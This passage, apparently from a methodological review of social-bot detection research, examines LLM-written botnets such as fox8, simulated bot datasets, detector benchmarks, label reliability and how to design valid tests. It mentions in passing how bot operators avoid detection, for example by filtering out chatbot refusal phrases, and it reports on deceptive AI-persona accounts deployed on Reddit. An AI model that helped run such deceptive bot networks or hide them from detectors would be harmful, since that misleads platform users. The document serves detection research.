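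The researchers who checked accounts in the mask debate came closer to testing for missed bots, because they examined a random sample of 500 accounts, flagged or not. They found none, but they judged each account individually by its profile, posts and interactions, so they could have missed bots that could be identified only as a group.

The two sides agree more on practice than their language suggests. Cresci and colleagues recommend trying several thresholds and always checking some of a detector's results by hand. They support such checks by citing *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a guide to the tool for social scientists. They also suggest confirming results with several detectors, which should remove some false alarms but cannot find a bot that all of them miss.

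Benchmarks that take their labels from a threshold do not include such a check. If someone used the 121 vaccine accounts as labelled bots, a detector that correctly identified every automated account would flag five of them, and its reported recall would be 4 per cent.

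## Collections of bots that write with language models

Annotators and older detectors judge an account partly by what it posts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write varied, fluent posts at almost no cost, so an operator no longer has to copy real people's tweets or repeat one advertisement. To test detectors on such bots, researchers need examples whose labels they can trust. They have found some because the operators made mistakes, and have built others themselves.

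### Whether readers recognise the text

Ordinary hand-labelling looks unpromising for bots that write with language models. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people two discussion threads each, with five replies per thread, and asked them to mark the replies that bots had written. Participants were right 42 per cent of the time, the same figure that earlier research had found for people who could talk to the accounts.

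If bots wrote half the replies, guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The readers did worse than that, so they seem to have had slightly wrong ideas about how bots write. In that case, hiring more annotators and taking the majority label would make the labels less accurate. If each annotator is right 42 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right only 35 per cent of the time.

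The test may have been unusually hard because the researchers asked the human writers to play personas, described in the same way as in the bots' instructions, so the humans' replies may have sounded less natural than ordinary posts. But the bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all from 2023, and newer models are unlikely to be easier to spot. Crowd workers had already missed three in four social spambots in 2017, before operators had such models.

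### Bots found through their own slips

ChatGPT refuses some requests with a stock phrase, and a carelessly run bot may tweet the refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand. About 76 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, and the other 24 looked like bots.

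Some of the likely bots repeatedly linked to the same three dubious websites, one of them called fox8.news. Yang and Menczer kept the 1,140 accounts that had linked to any of the three and named the network fox8. They added 1,140 human accounts, 285 from each of four older collections, and released the combined dataset as Fox-8-23.

The fox8 accounts would have been hard to find in any other way. They posted stolen selfies and a mix of original tweets, replies and retweets. Only about 3 per cent of their tweets linked to the three websites, and fewer than 1 per cent were slips. Yang and Menczer write that even experts cannot easily tell what these accounts are by inspecting them one at a time.

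If 24 per cent of the 9,112 accounts that posted the phrase were bots, there were about 2,190 of them, and roughly half are missing from the collection. The collection also leaves out bots from the fox8 network that never posted the phrase, because the researchers looked for the three websites only among accounts that had.

Many bots in the network may never have slipped. The 1,140 accounts had posted 1,205 slips among their recent tweets, so most had slipped only once. When most of the bots found have slipped only once, many others have probably not slipped at all. If every bot was equally likely to slip, these figures imply about 10,000 bots, nine in ten of which never did. This estimate is crude, and it would be too high if the operator had deleted some slips before Yang and Menczer counted them. But the fox8 accounts had 74 followers each on average, and only about 14 of those were other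 bots in the collection, so the network could have been larger.

The search would also miss every bot whose operator filters out refusals, which takes one line of code, or uses a model that does not refuse. Over 80 per cent of the slips came from requests for harmful or hateful content, so a bot that chats politely about a protest would rarely produce one. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg". Recall on Fox-8-23 therefore measures how well a detector finds one careless operator's bots, and is weak evidence of how well it finds bots that make no such mistakes.

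### How detectors did on fox8

With a threshold of 2.5 on its scale from 0 to 5, Botometer missed almost all the fox8 bots. Its makers had trained it before ChatGPT appeared, and the bots' activity looked normal.

Detectors of machine-written text did little better. GPTZero, a commercial tool, gave nearly all the tweets, including the refusals, a probability close to zero of being machine-written. OpenAI's classifier gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the other tweets covered the whole range. Yang and Menczer averaged the classifier's scores for each account and chose the threshold that worked best on Fox-8-23, which gave an F1 score of 0.84. If the method found nearly all the bots at that score, it also flagged roughly a third of the humans.

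The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41 per cent. Only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious on manual inspection. Many of them had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60 out of 100.

The human tweets in Fox-8-23 date from years before ChatGPT, so no modern language model can have written them, and in that respect their "human" labels are unusually reliable. But the bots' tweets date from around 2023 and mostly concern cryptocurrency, so a detector could separate the two classes by the date or subject of the tweets, much as one word separated the classes in cresci-2017.

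### Bots that researchers built for Reddit

Researchers who build their own bots know exactly which accounts are bots. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *BotSim*, using data from Reddit, a site of topic-based forums. They collected posts and comments written in six news forums between June 2023 and June 2024, and kept 1,907 real accounts. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to run 1,000 bots in a copy of these forums. The bots discussed the news and spread disinformation about three subjects, including the war in Ukraine.

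BotSim-24 was harder for most detectors than older collections. The table gives accuracy when researchers train and test a detector on the same collection.

| Detector | Data it uses | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commoner label for every account | None | 56% | 66% |
| AdaBoost | Profile and activity figures | 86% | 78% |
| Wei and Nguyen's method | Text of posts | 71% | 51% |
| RoBERTa | Text and profile | 85% | 68% |
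| BotRGCN | Text, profile and connections | 87% | 90% |

The method that used only text did worse than labelling every account human. Qiao and colleagues also asked language models to classify the accounts from their posts. GPT-4 was 39 per cent accurate with no examples and 71 per cent with five.

BotRGCN scored high because of how the simulation was set up. The humans had written their comments before it began, so bots could reply to humans but no human ever replied to a bot. A detector that uses connections can learn this pattern instead of how the bots behave. Qiao and colleagues tested this explanation by reversing the direction of some replies at random. The detectors' scores fell as the proportion of reversed replies rose to about half, then recovered as it rose further, presumably because the detectors could learn the reversed pattern.

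Only the bot labels are certain. The human accounts come from ordinary Reddit threads, written when anyone could use ChatGPT, and the researchers filtered and labelled them by the usual methods. Some of the 1,907 human accounts may therefore be other people's bots. Fox-8-23 avoids this problem by using old human tweets, but its human and bot tweets therefore come from different periods.

The bots in BotSim-24 are less varied than real ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote all their posts to serve one set of goals. No real users or moderators saw the bots, so nobody could remove the unconvincing ones, whereas bots that remain on a real platform have already got past its defences. A detector might therefore fail on BotSim-24 and still catch real bots, or do well on it by learning patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini.

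### GraphMind and detectors trained on older data

In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 bots with a more lifelike network of followers than earlier simulations had, and combined them with 1,000 human accounts from TwiBot-20. They report that detectors trained on TwiBot-22 became much less effective when tested on this system, which they call GraphMind.

Plain accuracy is hard to compare across the two datasets because half the accounts in GraphMind are bots, while about 29 per cent of those in the standard TwiBot-22 test set are labelled as bots. The table therefore converts Bu and colleagues' accuracy and F1 scores into balanced accuracy, assuming that they used that test set. On GraphMind, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy.

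| Detector | TwiBot-22: accuracy | TwiBot-22: balanced accuracy | GraphMind: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Nguyen's method (text) | 70% | 67% | 51% |
| GCN (connections) | 82% | 70% | 62% |
| BotRGCN (connections) | 82% | 71% | 72% |
| GAT (connections) | 76% | 68% | 77% |
| S-HGN (connections) | 77% | 64% | 71% |
| RGT (connections) | 74% | 63% | 74% |

The text detector fell to chance level, as it had on BotSim-24, and GCN also did worse. The other four detectors did at least as well on the simulated bots as on the collection they were trained on. Most of the apparent drop arises because these detectors had already done poorly on TwiBot-22, whose labels are doubtful.

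Some of the figures also look unreliable. In the same comparison, the scores for BotSim-24 exactly match those *BotSim* had published for detectors trained on BotSim-24 itself, so they are not evidence about detectors trained on older data. For three detectors based on profile data, the GraphMind scores are identical to those for EvoBot, another simulated collection, so one set may be a copying error.

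Bu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of simulated and real networks is still largely qualitative. They also note that the bots may be well connected to each other but cut off from everyone else, which could help a detector find them. A more realistic simulation would need people who respond to the bots. *BotVerse* (2026) moves towards this by feeding real data from the social network Bluesky into its simulation, so researchers can study disinformation without releasing bots on a live network.

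### An experiment with people and adaptive bots

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, March 2026) tested both people and detectors on bots that real users could encounter. It analysed a five-day experiment on DartPost, a research platform that resembles Twitter. The organisers recruited 225 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and added 80 bots, divided among four campaigns on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. The bots behaved in new ways because they used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its actions according to rewards, but their writing was not necessarily new.

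At the end of each day, participants named the accounts they suspected were bots. Nobody told them whether they were right. Only 86 of the 225 participants took an active part.

La Gatta and colleagues trained two detectors, BotBuster and RFS, on each of three older collections and applied them to the new accounts without further training. BotBuster combines separate models for posts, profiles and activity, and RFS is a random forest that uses a small set of features.

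| Detector | Trained on | Accuracy on that collection | Accuracy in the experiment | New bots found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster | TwiBot-20 | 81.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| BotBuster | cresci-2017 | 97.1% | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| BotBuster | Honeypot collection | 89.9% | 42.9% | 38.8% |
| RFS | TwiBot-20 | 74.6% | 47.4% | 65.0% |
| RFS | cresci-2017 | 95.7% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| RFS | Honeypot collection | 86.0% | 51.3% | 100% |
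| Participants' reports | – | – | 64.5% | 51.3% |

None of the trained detectors did much better than chance, which is about 50 per cent here. RFS trained on the honeypot collection found every bot, but only by flagging every account. It may have done this because accounts on a platform a few days old have short histories and few followers. Its F1 score of 0.68 was still higher than the participants' 0.58. Four language models that judged the accounts from a few examples were between 48 and 53 per cent accurate.

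The change of platform and users could explain much of the fall in performance, even if the bots had not adapted. The experiment had no ordinary bots for comparison, and the detectors that Hays and colleagues tested also did little better than chance on most unfamiliar collections of ordinary bots. Adaptation is a plausible explanation for RFS, because the bots had learned to avoid that detector.

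The participants did best, but their advantage is smaller than it appears. La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to reports from people who had identified bots more accurately, and measured that accuracy using the true labels of the same accounts. A platform would not have those labels. Without this weighting, counting every reported account as a bot gave an accuracy of 58.4 per cent.

The scores cover fewer accounts than the 305 that the study describes. The participants' scores are consistent with 166 accounts (the 80 bots and the 86 active people), and the detectors' scores with 156. Labelling all 305 accounts human would have been 74 per cent accurate.

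Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots, and they did not improve over the five days. Reports were more reliable when several people agreed. Of the accounts reported once, 47 per cent were bots, compared with 86 per cent of the seven accounts reported four times. Native English speakers identified bots much more accurately than the others, perhaps because they knew the American debates better.

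Combining people's reports with detectors should help because the two mostly flagged different accounts, with a Cohen's kappa below 0.1. To test this, La Gatta and colleagues retrained the detectors on some of the experiment's own accounts, so the bots were no longer unfamiliar. RFS rose to 71.9 per cent, and the best combination of detectors reached 77.7 per cent. Adding the participants' reports raised this to 79.5 per cent, a gain of about three accounts.

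They recommend another combination for its F1 score of 0.801, the highest in the study. But its precision was 0.741 and its recall 0.746, and an F1 score must lie between the two. The correct figure is about 0.74, which is no better than the detectors achieved without any human reports.

Human reports may be more useful as training data. La Gatta and colleagues retrained detectors each day on the accounts that participants had reported so far. This improved one language model's F1 score by up to 20 per cent on some days but made the model worse on others. Platforms would still have to find the bots that nobody reports.

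### Near-perfect scores on Fox-8-23 and BotSim-24

A month later, in *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported accuracies of 98.5 per cent on Fox-8-23 and 97.5 per cent on BotSim-24. Their detector combines an account's profile, the order of its tweets, replies and retweets, and scores from two detectors of machine-written text. They split each collection at random into training and test sets, so bots from the same network appeared in both.

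They also ran the detector with parts of the data removed, which shows where the high scores come from.

| Data used | Fox-8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Scores for machine-written text only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile alone did as well as the full detector on Fox-8-23 and slightly better on BotSim-24. Removing the text scores from the full detector lowered its result by 0.4 percentage points on Fox-8-23, or two accounts out of 456, and improved it on BotSim-24. These results do not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that all three kinds of data are needed.

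The profiles probably reflect how each collection was made. Many fox8 profiles mention cryptocurrency because one operator wanted them to. In BotSim-24, a language model invented the bots' names and descriptions, while real Reddit users had written their own. Wang and colleagues analysed this profile text with GPT-2, an older language model, which may have learned to recognise one operator's interests or one model's style. Classifiers that used only numbers from the profiles and activity had reached 71 to 78 per cent on BotSim-24.

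When Qiao, Tang and colleagues trained a random forest on profile data from other collections, it did worse than guessing on the fox8 bots. Profile data is therefore an excellent clue to this network for a detector trained on part of it, but can mislead other detectors. The team's full method did well on the same bots without training on any of them, which is much better evidence that a method can find new bots than a score of 98.5 per cent on a random split.

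Wang and colleagues also reverse the counts for BotSim-24, listing 1,000 genuine users and 1,906 bots. If they also swapped the labels in their experiments, accuracy would be unaffected, but their precision and recall would measure how well the detectors identify humans instead of bots.

In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (June 2026) argues that detectors should rely on profiles and account history because language models cannot rewrite them. On 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts, a random forest that used features such as account age and number of followers had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used the account's description and a single tweet. Katyal then altered the bots' tweets to look more like people's, for example by removing links and hashtags. The AUC of the text-based classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785 on the test accounts, while that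 of the history-based one hardly changed.

The second result was certain in advance, because the history-based classifier does not read tweets. The first depends heavily on which accounts the collection contains. In this collection, 46 per cent of the humans and 1 per cent of the bots had a verified badge, so the classifier could use the same shortcut that worked on TwiBot-20. Katyal calculated account ages as of January 2018, so the collection also predates bots that write with modern language models.

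Account age differed more between the two classes than any other feature. Bot accounts were about four years old on average, and human accounts were more than six and a half. Most of the fox8 accounts were over seven years old when Yang and Menczer found them, so a detector that relied on age would probably have classified them as human.

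## When a labelled collection can test a method

A test can distinguish a good bot detector from a useless one only if the two would probably get different scores. On many labelled collections, they would score almost the same.

### A working method that scores 0.52

Suppose a collection has 1,000 polluters and 1,000 legitimate users, but only 50 of the polluters are the kind a method is designed to find, such as bots that chat inside one political discussion. The method flags 80 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 3 per cent of all other accounts. A useless method flags 3 per cent of all accounts at random.

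| | Working method | Useless method |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged, of 50 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Other polluters flagged, of 950 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Legitimate users flagged, of 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Recall over all polluters | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The gap of 0.02 is larger than chance would normally produce, since random variation moves the useless method's balanced accuracy by only about 0.004. But a method that finds no disguised bots would also reach 0.52 if the polluters in this collection happened to post slightly more links than the legitimate users. Reporting the score as "around 0.5" would hide the gap.

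Hidden bots in the legitimate class can remove even this gap. If 50 more bots of the target kind were among the accounts labelled legitimate, the working method would flag 6.9 per cent of both classes, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.50. If all 1,000 polluters were targets and the legitimate class contained none, its balanced accuracy would be 0.885.

### How far a score should change a belief

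Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds that the method works, after the test = odds before × P(outcome if it works) / P(outcome if it does not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts with even odds and observes a balanced accuracy between 0.45 and 0.55. In the collection with 50 targets, the working method and the useless one would both almost certainly score in that range, so the ratio is about 1, the odds stay even, and the result is inconclusive.

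In the collection where every polluter is a target, a working method would get this score only if something had gone wrong with the test, perhaps one time in 100. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.01, and the probability that the method works falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. On the other collection, the same score is not evidence either way.

Usually the tester does not know whether the collection is suitable. The method may work or not, and the collection may be suitable or not, which makes four combinations. Suppose all four are equally likely at first, and that only a working method on a suitable collection gets a good score. A score near chance then rules out that combination and leaves the other three equally likely. The probability that the method works drops from a half to a third, and so does the probability that the collection is suitable.

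So a poor score on a collection of unknown quality is mild evidence against both the method and the collection, but it can't show which is at fault. In one of the three remaining combinations, both are. If the tester then learns that the collection is unsuitable, the odds that the method works only return to even, as they were before the test.

Nasim and colleagues got Gini coefficients of about 0.5 on the honeypot collection and took this as a sign that traditional collections hide content-polluting bots. But a method that finds nothing would have given them the same reason to say so. Evidence about the collection has to come from something other than the method's score, such as a count of the accounts that promoted each of the most common links and posted little else.

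### Five conditions

The earlier cases suggest five things to check before a score counts for or against a method:

1. The collection contains enough bots of the kind the method targets. With 50 of them, a method whose true recall is 80 per cent will usually score between 69 and 91 per cent. With five, each bot is worth 20 points.
2. The collection records the data that the method reads, in the same form and in similar amounts per account.
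3. The people who made the labels did not use the signal that the method reads. Cresci and colleagues call the opposite situation feature leakage.
4. The legitimate class is clean, with far fewer target bots than the polluter class, and its members resemble ordinary users.
5. The labels and the method apply to the same unit, whether that is a tweet, an account or a campaign.

A method's score can depend heavily on whether we count accounts or campaigns. Suppose a collection has one campaign of 500 bots and ten campaigns of five, and a method finds only the largest. Its recall is 91 per cent by account and 9 per cent by campaign. Such a result is quite likely because, as Cresci notes, large groups are easier to detect.

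A collection that breaks one of these conditions can make a method's score too low or too high. A low score is weaker evidence against a method if the collection lacks the bots the method targets or the data it needs, or if some of the accounts labelled legitimate are bots. A high score is weaker evidence for a method if the labels were based on the same signal the method uses, or if the legitimate accounts are unusual, like the earthquake witnesses in cresci-2017.

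| Test | Target bots present | Data recorded | Labels independent of the signal | Legitimate class | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link diversity, honeypot collection | Apparently few | Yes, but perhaps with shortened links | Yes | Probably fairly clean | Links scored, accounts labelled |
| Link diversity, Gilani and colleagues' collection | Unknown | No, only the number of links | Yes | Excludes news outlets, which count as bots | Links scored, accounts labelled |
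| Topic scores, honeypot collection | Apparently few | Yes | Yes | May differ from polluters in language | Match |
| Post-weighting, inactive-account set | Probably | About 12 posts per account | Yes | Includes bots that Twitter missed | Posts weighted, accounts labelled |
| Digital DNA, mayoral bots | Yes | Yes | Partly, since labellers compared behaviour | Clean, but all had replied to a stranger | Match |
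| Connection-based detectors, TwiBot-22 | Unknown | Yes | No, similar detectors helped make the labels | Includes bots that those detectors missed | Match |
| Machine-text classifier, Fox-8-23 | Yes, from one network | Yes | Partly, since the text gave the bots away | Human, but from earlier years | Tweets scored, accounts labelled |
| Connection-based detectors, BotSim-24 | Yes, simulated | Yes | Yes | Real users who could not reply to bots | Match |

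None of these tests meets all five conditions. The test of Digital DNA on the mayoral bots comes closest, but its main faults would inflate the method's score. The main faults of the link-diversity trial on the honeypot collection would instead make a working method look ineffective.

### When the excuse protects a bad method

When a method fails on a labelled collection, its developer can always say that the collection was unable to show that the method works. This may be true, but if the developer says it after every failure, no result can count against the method. Suppose a useless method has a 5 per cent chance of scoring well on any one collection, through luck or some quirk of the data. Over ten collections, it has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one good score, which the developer can publish while blaming the other collections for the failures.

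Developers can avoid this by naming the suitable collections, and the score that would count as failure, before they run any tests. They should also treat high and low scores the same way. If the honeypot collection has too few disguised bots for a low score to matter, a high score on it is also weak evidence that the method can find disguised bots.

If a method failed because its targets were only 5 per cent of the polluters, it should do well on those accounts once someone has picked them out by other means. Others can check this, and if the method still fails, the collection was not the problem.

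### Planted accounts of known kind

Testers avoid most of the labelling problem if they know who runs the bots. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes the largest early test of this kind, a DARPA competition, from the competitors' side. In late 2014 several teams were already running bots on Twitter in a separate contest about countering anti-vaccine misinformation. The company Pacific Social recorded the activity and knew which accounts the teams operated.

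DARPA's competitors had four weeks to find the 39 pro-vaccine bots among 7,038 accounts, in a replay of 4.1 million tweets. They did not know how many bots there were. Teams earned one point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found every bot also got a point for each remaining day. The published results list six teams.

| Team | Bots found, of 39 | Wrong guesses | Days left when all were found | Score |
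|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana University and partners | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

A random guess had about a 1 in 180 chance of being right, so even the last team's 38 correct guesses out of 94 could not be luck. The labels came from the operators' records, not from anything a detector reads, so this test meets the condition on labels better than any of the earlier cases.

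But the contest did not test detectors working alone. The server told teams at once whether each guess was right, which no platform or social scientist could do for a real campaign. Each confirmed bot helped teams find others. The Southern California team found four bots with the help of manual inspection, then 21 more, partly by looking at connections to known bots. Under the scoring rules, a guess would raise a team's score on average if it was more than 20 per cent likely to be right, so teams could risk wrong guesses to get more information.

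The three leading teams found that machine learning alone was not enough, because they lacked training data. Indiana's analysis showed that the 39 bots were of only two types, designed by two teams. The contest therefore showed that people with good software can uncover those two operators' bots, but it did not test whether they can uncover any operator's.

Planting bot accounts does not help test a detector if the accounts do nothing it could detect. In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues ran an automated account on each of eight platforms and used OpenAI's models to generate the posts. They conclude that every platform failed to detect the bots. But for ethical reasons, the accounts never interacted with anyone and posted only the word "test", or on TikTok a video with that caption.

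Even an excellent detector of machine-written text would have let the word "test" through, so the fact that it got through is little evidence about whether the platforms can detect such text. Radivojevic and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this. Facebook and Instagram each suspended the first three accounts before a fourth survived, so they do not seem to have failed completely.

More realistic accounts give more information but deceive people. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 accounts that posted AI-written content on Reddit under invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, Reddit removed 21 of the 34. That is a recall of 62 per cent on bots of known origin. However, the order of events is unclear, so some removals may not have resulted from Reddit's own detection.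 There is no figure for real users removed by mistake.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. A closed research platform like DartPost avoids deceiving its users, but they know they are in an experiment.

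A researcher can also plant an account inside someone else's botnet. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) studies bots that push a slogan into Twitter's list of trending topics by tweeting it with random Turkish words, then deleting the tweets almost immediately. In earlier work, Elmas's team gave a decoy account's password to a phishing site that the fake trends advertised. The account joined the botnet and took part in 563 attacks in six months.

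This confirmed that software produced the pattern, so Elmas could use the pattern to label about 212,000 accounts. Of the 195,116 found in Twitter's 1 per cent sample of tweets, 59 per cent were still on the platform.

These labels are unusually reliable, but few detectors could use them. The incriminating tweets are gone, and many of the accounts post nothing else, so a collection gathered afterwards would fail the condition on data. Some of the accounts may also belong to people whose passwords were stolen in the same way. Those accounts would be bots only during the attacks, which is presumably why Elmas's dataset records the attack times.

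### Accounts that platforms have removed

Platforms can see sign-in data that outsiders can't, so the accounts they remove are another possible source of ground truth. Twitter published the tweets of accounts it had linked to state-backed influence campaigns. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used this archive to test ways of finding coordinated accounts in campaigns from China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE, Iran, Russia and Venezuela.

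One method connects accounts that share the same links, retweets, hashtag sequences or similar text, or that quickly retweet the same users. It then flags the most central accounts in the network. It used no labels for training, and its AUC averaged 0.83. A classifier trained on labelled accounts reached an AUC of 0.94, with a precision of 0.96.

The archive is good evidence that the accounts broke Twitter's rules, but Luceri and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company knows how Twitter found them. If Twitter looked for accounts that behaved alike, the labels are not independent of the method, which may be detecting the same signal Twitter used. The archive also includes people paid to post, so its labels mark coordinated manipulation, not automation.

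The comparison group is another weakness. Luceri and colleagues used ordinary users who had posted the campaigns' hashtags, and collected up to 100 tweets from each during a campaign. Their totals average about 5,100 tweets per campaign account and 80 per ordinary user. An account with 60 times as many recorded tweets has far more chances to post the same link as another account, so some of the method's success may come from the difference in the amount of data.

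*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) describes a partial remedy, a set of comparison accounts for 26 campaigns that includes the accounts' posts on other subjects. These posts would matter a great deal for the link-diversity method, because a collection that keeps only a user's posts about one topic discards most of the other links that the method counts.

Removals also miss many accounts. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) compares the 7,340 accounts that Twitter removed in 2020 and attributed to the AKP, Turkey's governing party, with 7,973 suspected accounts that the researchers found live on the platform. If all the suspected accounts belonged to the same operation, Twitter had removed fewer than half of the operation's accounts, but the labels on the suspected accounts are uncertain.

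Researchers can measure the gap directly by buying fake activity. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought followers, likes, views, shares and comments for their own posts on seven platforms. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered this activity, and five weeks later checked which of them were gone.

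| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% |
| X | 82% |
| YouTube | 55% |
| Bluesky | 55% |
| Facebook | 39% |
| Instagram | 22% |
| TikTok | 4% |

The average across the seven platforms was 50.4 per cent. Anyone could buy these accounts, so platforms may do worse against bots that one operator built to pass as ordinary people. Removal data are therefore more useful for labelling polluters than for labelling legitimate accounts, which need another source.

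### Labels by subtype

In the example of 50 targets among 1,000 polluters, labels by type would show which method works, because the working method would find 80 per cent of its targets and the useless one 3 per cent. The separate groups in cresci-2017 allow this kind of check, as the crowd workers' very different results on the Amazon and mayoral bots showed.

Hays and colleagues tried a broader version. They grouped the bots from several collections into seven types, using categories from a newer Botometer, and trained a short decision tree for each type to separate it from an equal number of humans. Accuracy was 0.94 for fake followers, 0.89 for spammers, 0.88 for bots that declare themselves, 0.86 for "simple" bots, 0.76 for a mixed group and 0.73 for financial bots. It was perfect for political bots, possibly because there were few of them.

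But these types mostly match the collections the bots came from. The "simple" type consists entirely of the honeypot polluters, so it groups friend infiltrators with accounts that repeat one advertisement. The financial type also comes from a single collection, so a score for either type is just another score for its collection. Subtype labels help only if they describe what each bot did and someone assigns them without using the method under test.

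### Thresholds fixed before the test

A method also gets an unfair advantage if its developers choose the threshold after seeing the labels. To measure how much difference this can make, Luceri and colleagues first ran each kind of comparison between accounts with the thresholds from earlier papers, then searched for the settings that gave the best AUC on the removed accounts.

| Behaviour compared | AUC with earlier thresholds | AUC with tuned thresholds |
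|---|---|---|
| Quickly retweeting the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Retweeting the same tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Sharing the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Using the same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Posting similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

For a yes/no answer at a single threshold, the AUC equals balanced accuracy, so most of the earlier settings did only slightly better than chance. The tuned figures are probably too high, because the team seems to have chosen the settings using the same accounts it scored. Tuning on five of the country groups and testing on the sixth would give a fairer estimate.

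The researchers who chose the earlier thresholds had no labels and set strict limits to avoid accusing real users. Strict limits lower recall and therefore balanced accuracy, so the low scores do not show that the thresholds were mistakes. A threshold fixed in advance has to suit the purpose of the test, or a cautious method will look useless.

The link-diversity method has no published threshold, so a decisive rerun would have to fix one in advance, such as a Gini coefficient of 0.4. It would then have to apply that threshold separately to each widely shared link, both in the removed accounts' tweets and in an equally complete record of ordinary users' tweets.

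The choice of campaign would matter too. Luceri and colleagues' network of shared links included 94 per cent of the Russian accounts but only 44 per cent of the Cuban ones, so the Russian campaigns are more likely to contain the method's targets. Accounts that post the same link may also post many other things, so someone would first have to check by hand that some campaigns promoted one link and little else. If they did, and their links fell below 0.4 no more often than links shared by ordinary users, that would be strong evidence that the method does not work.
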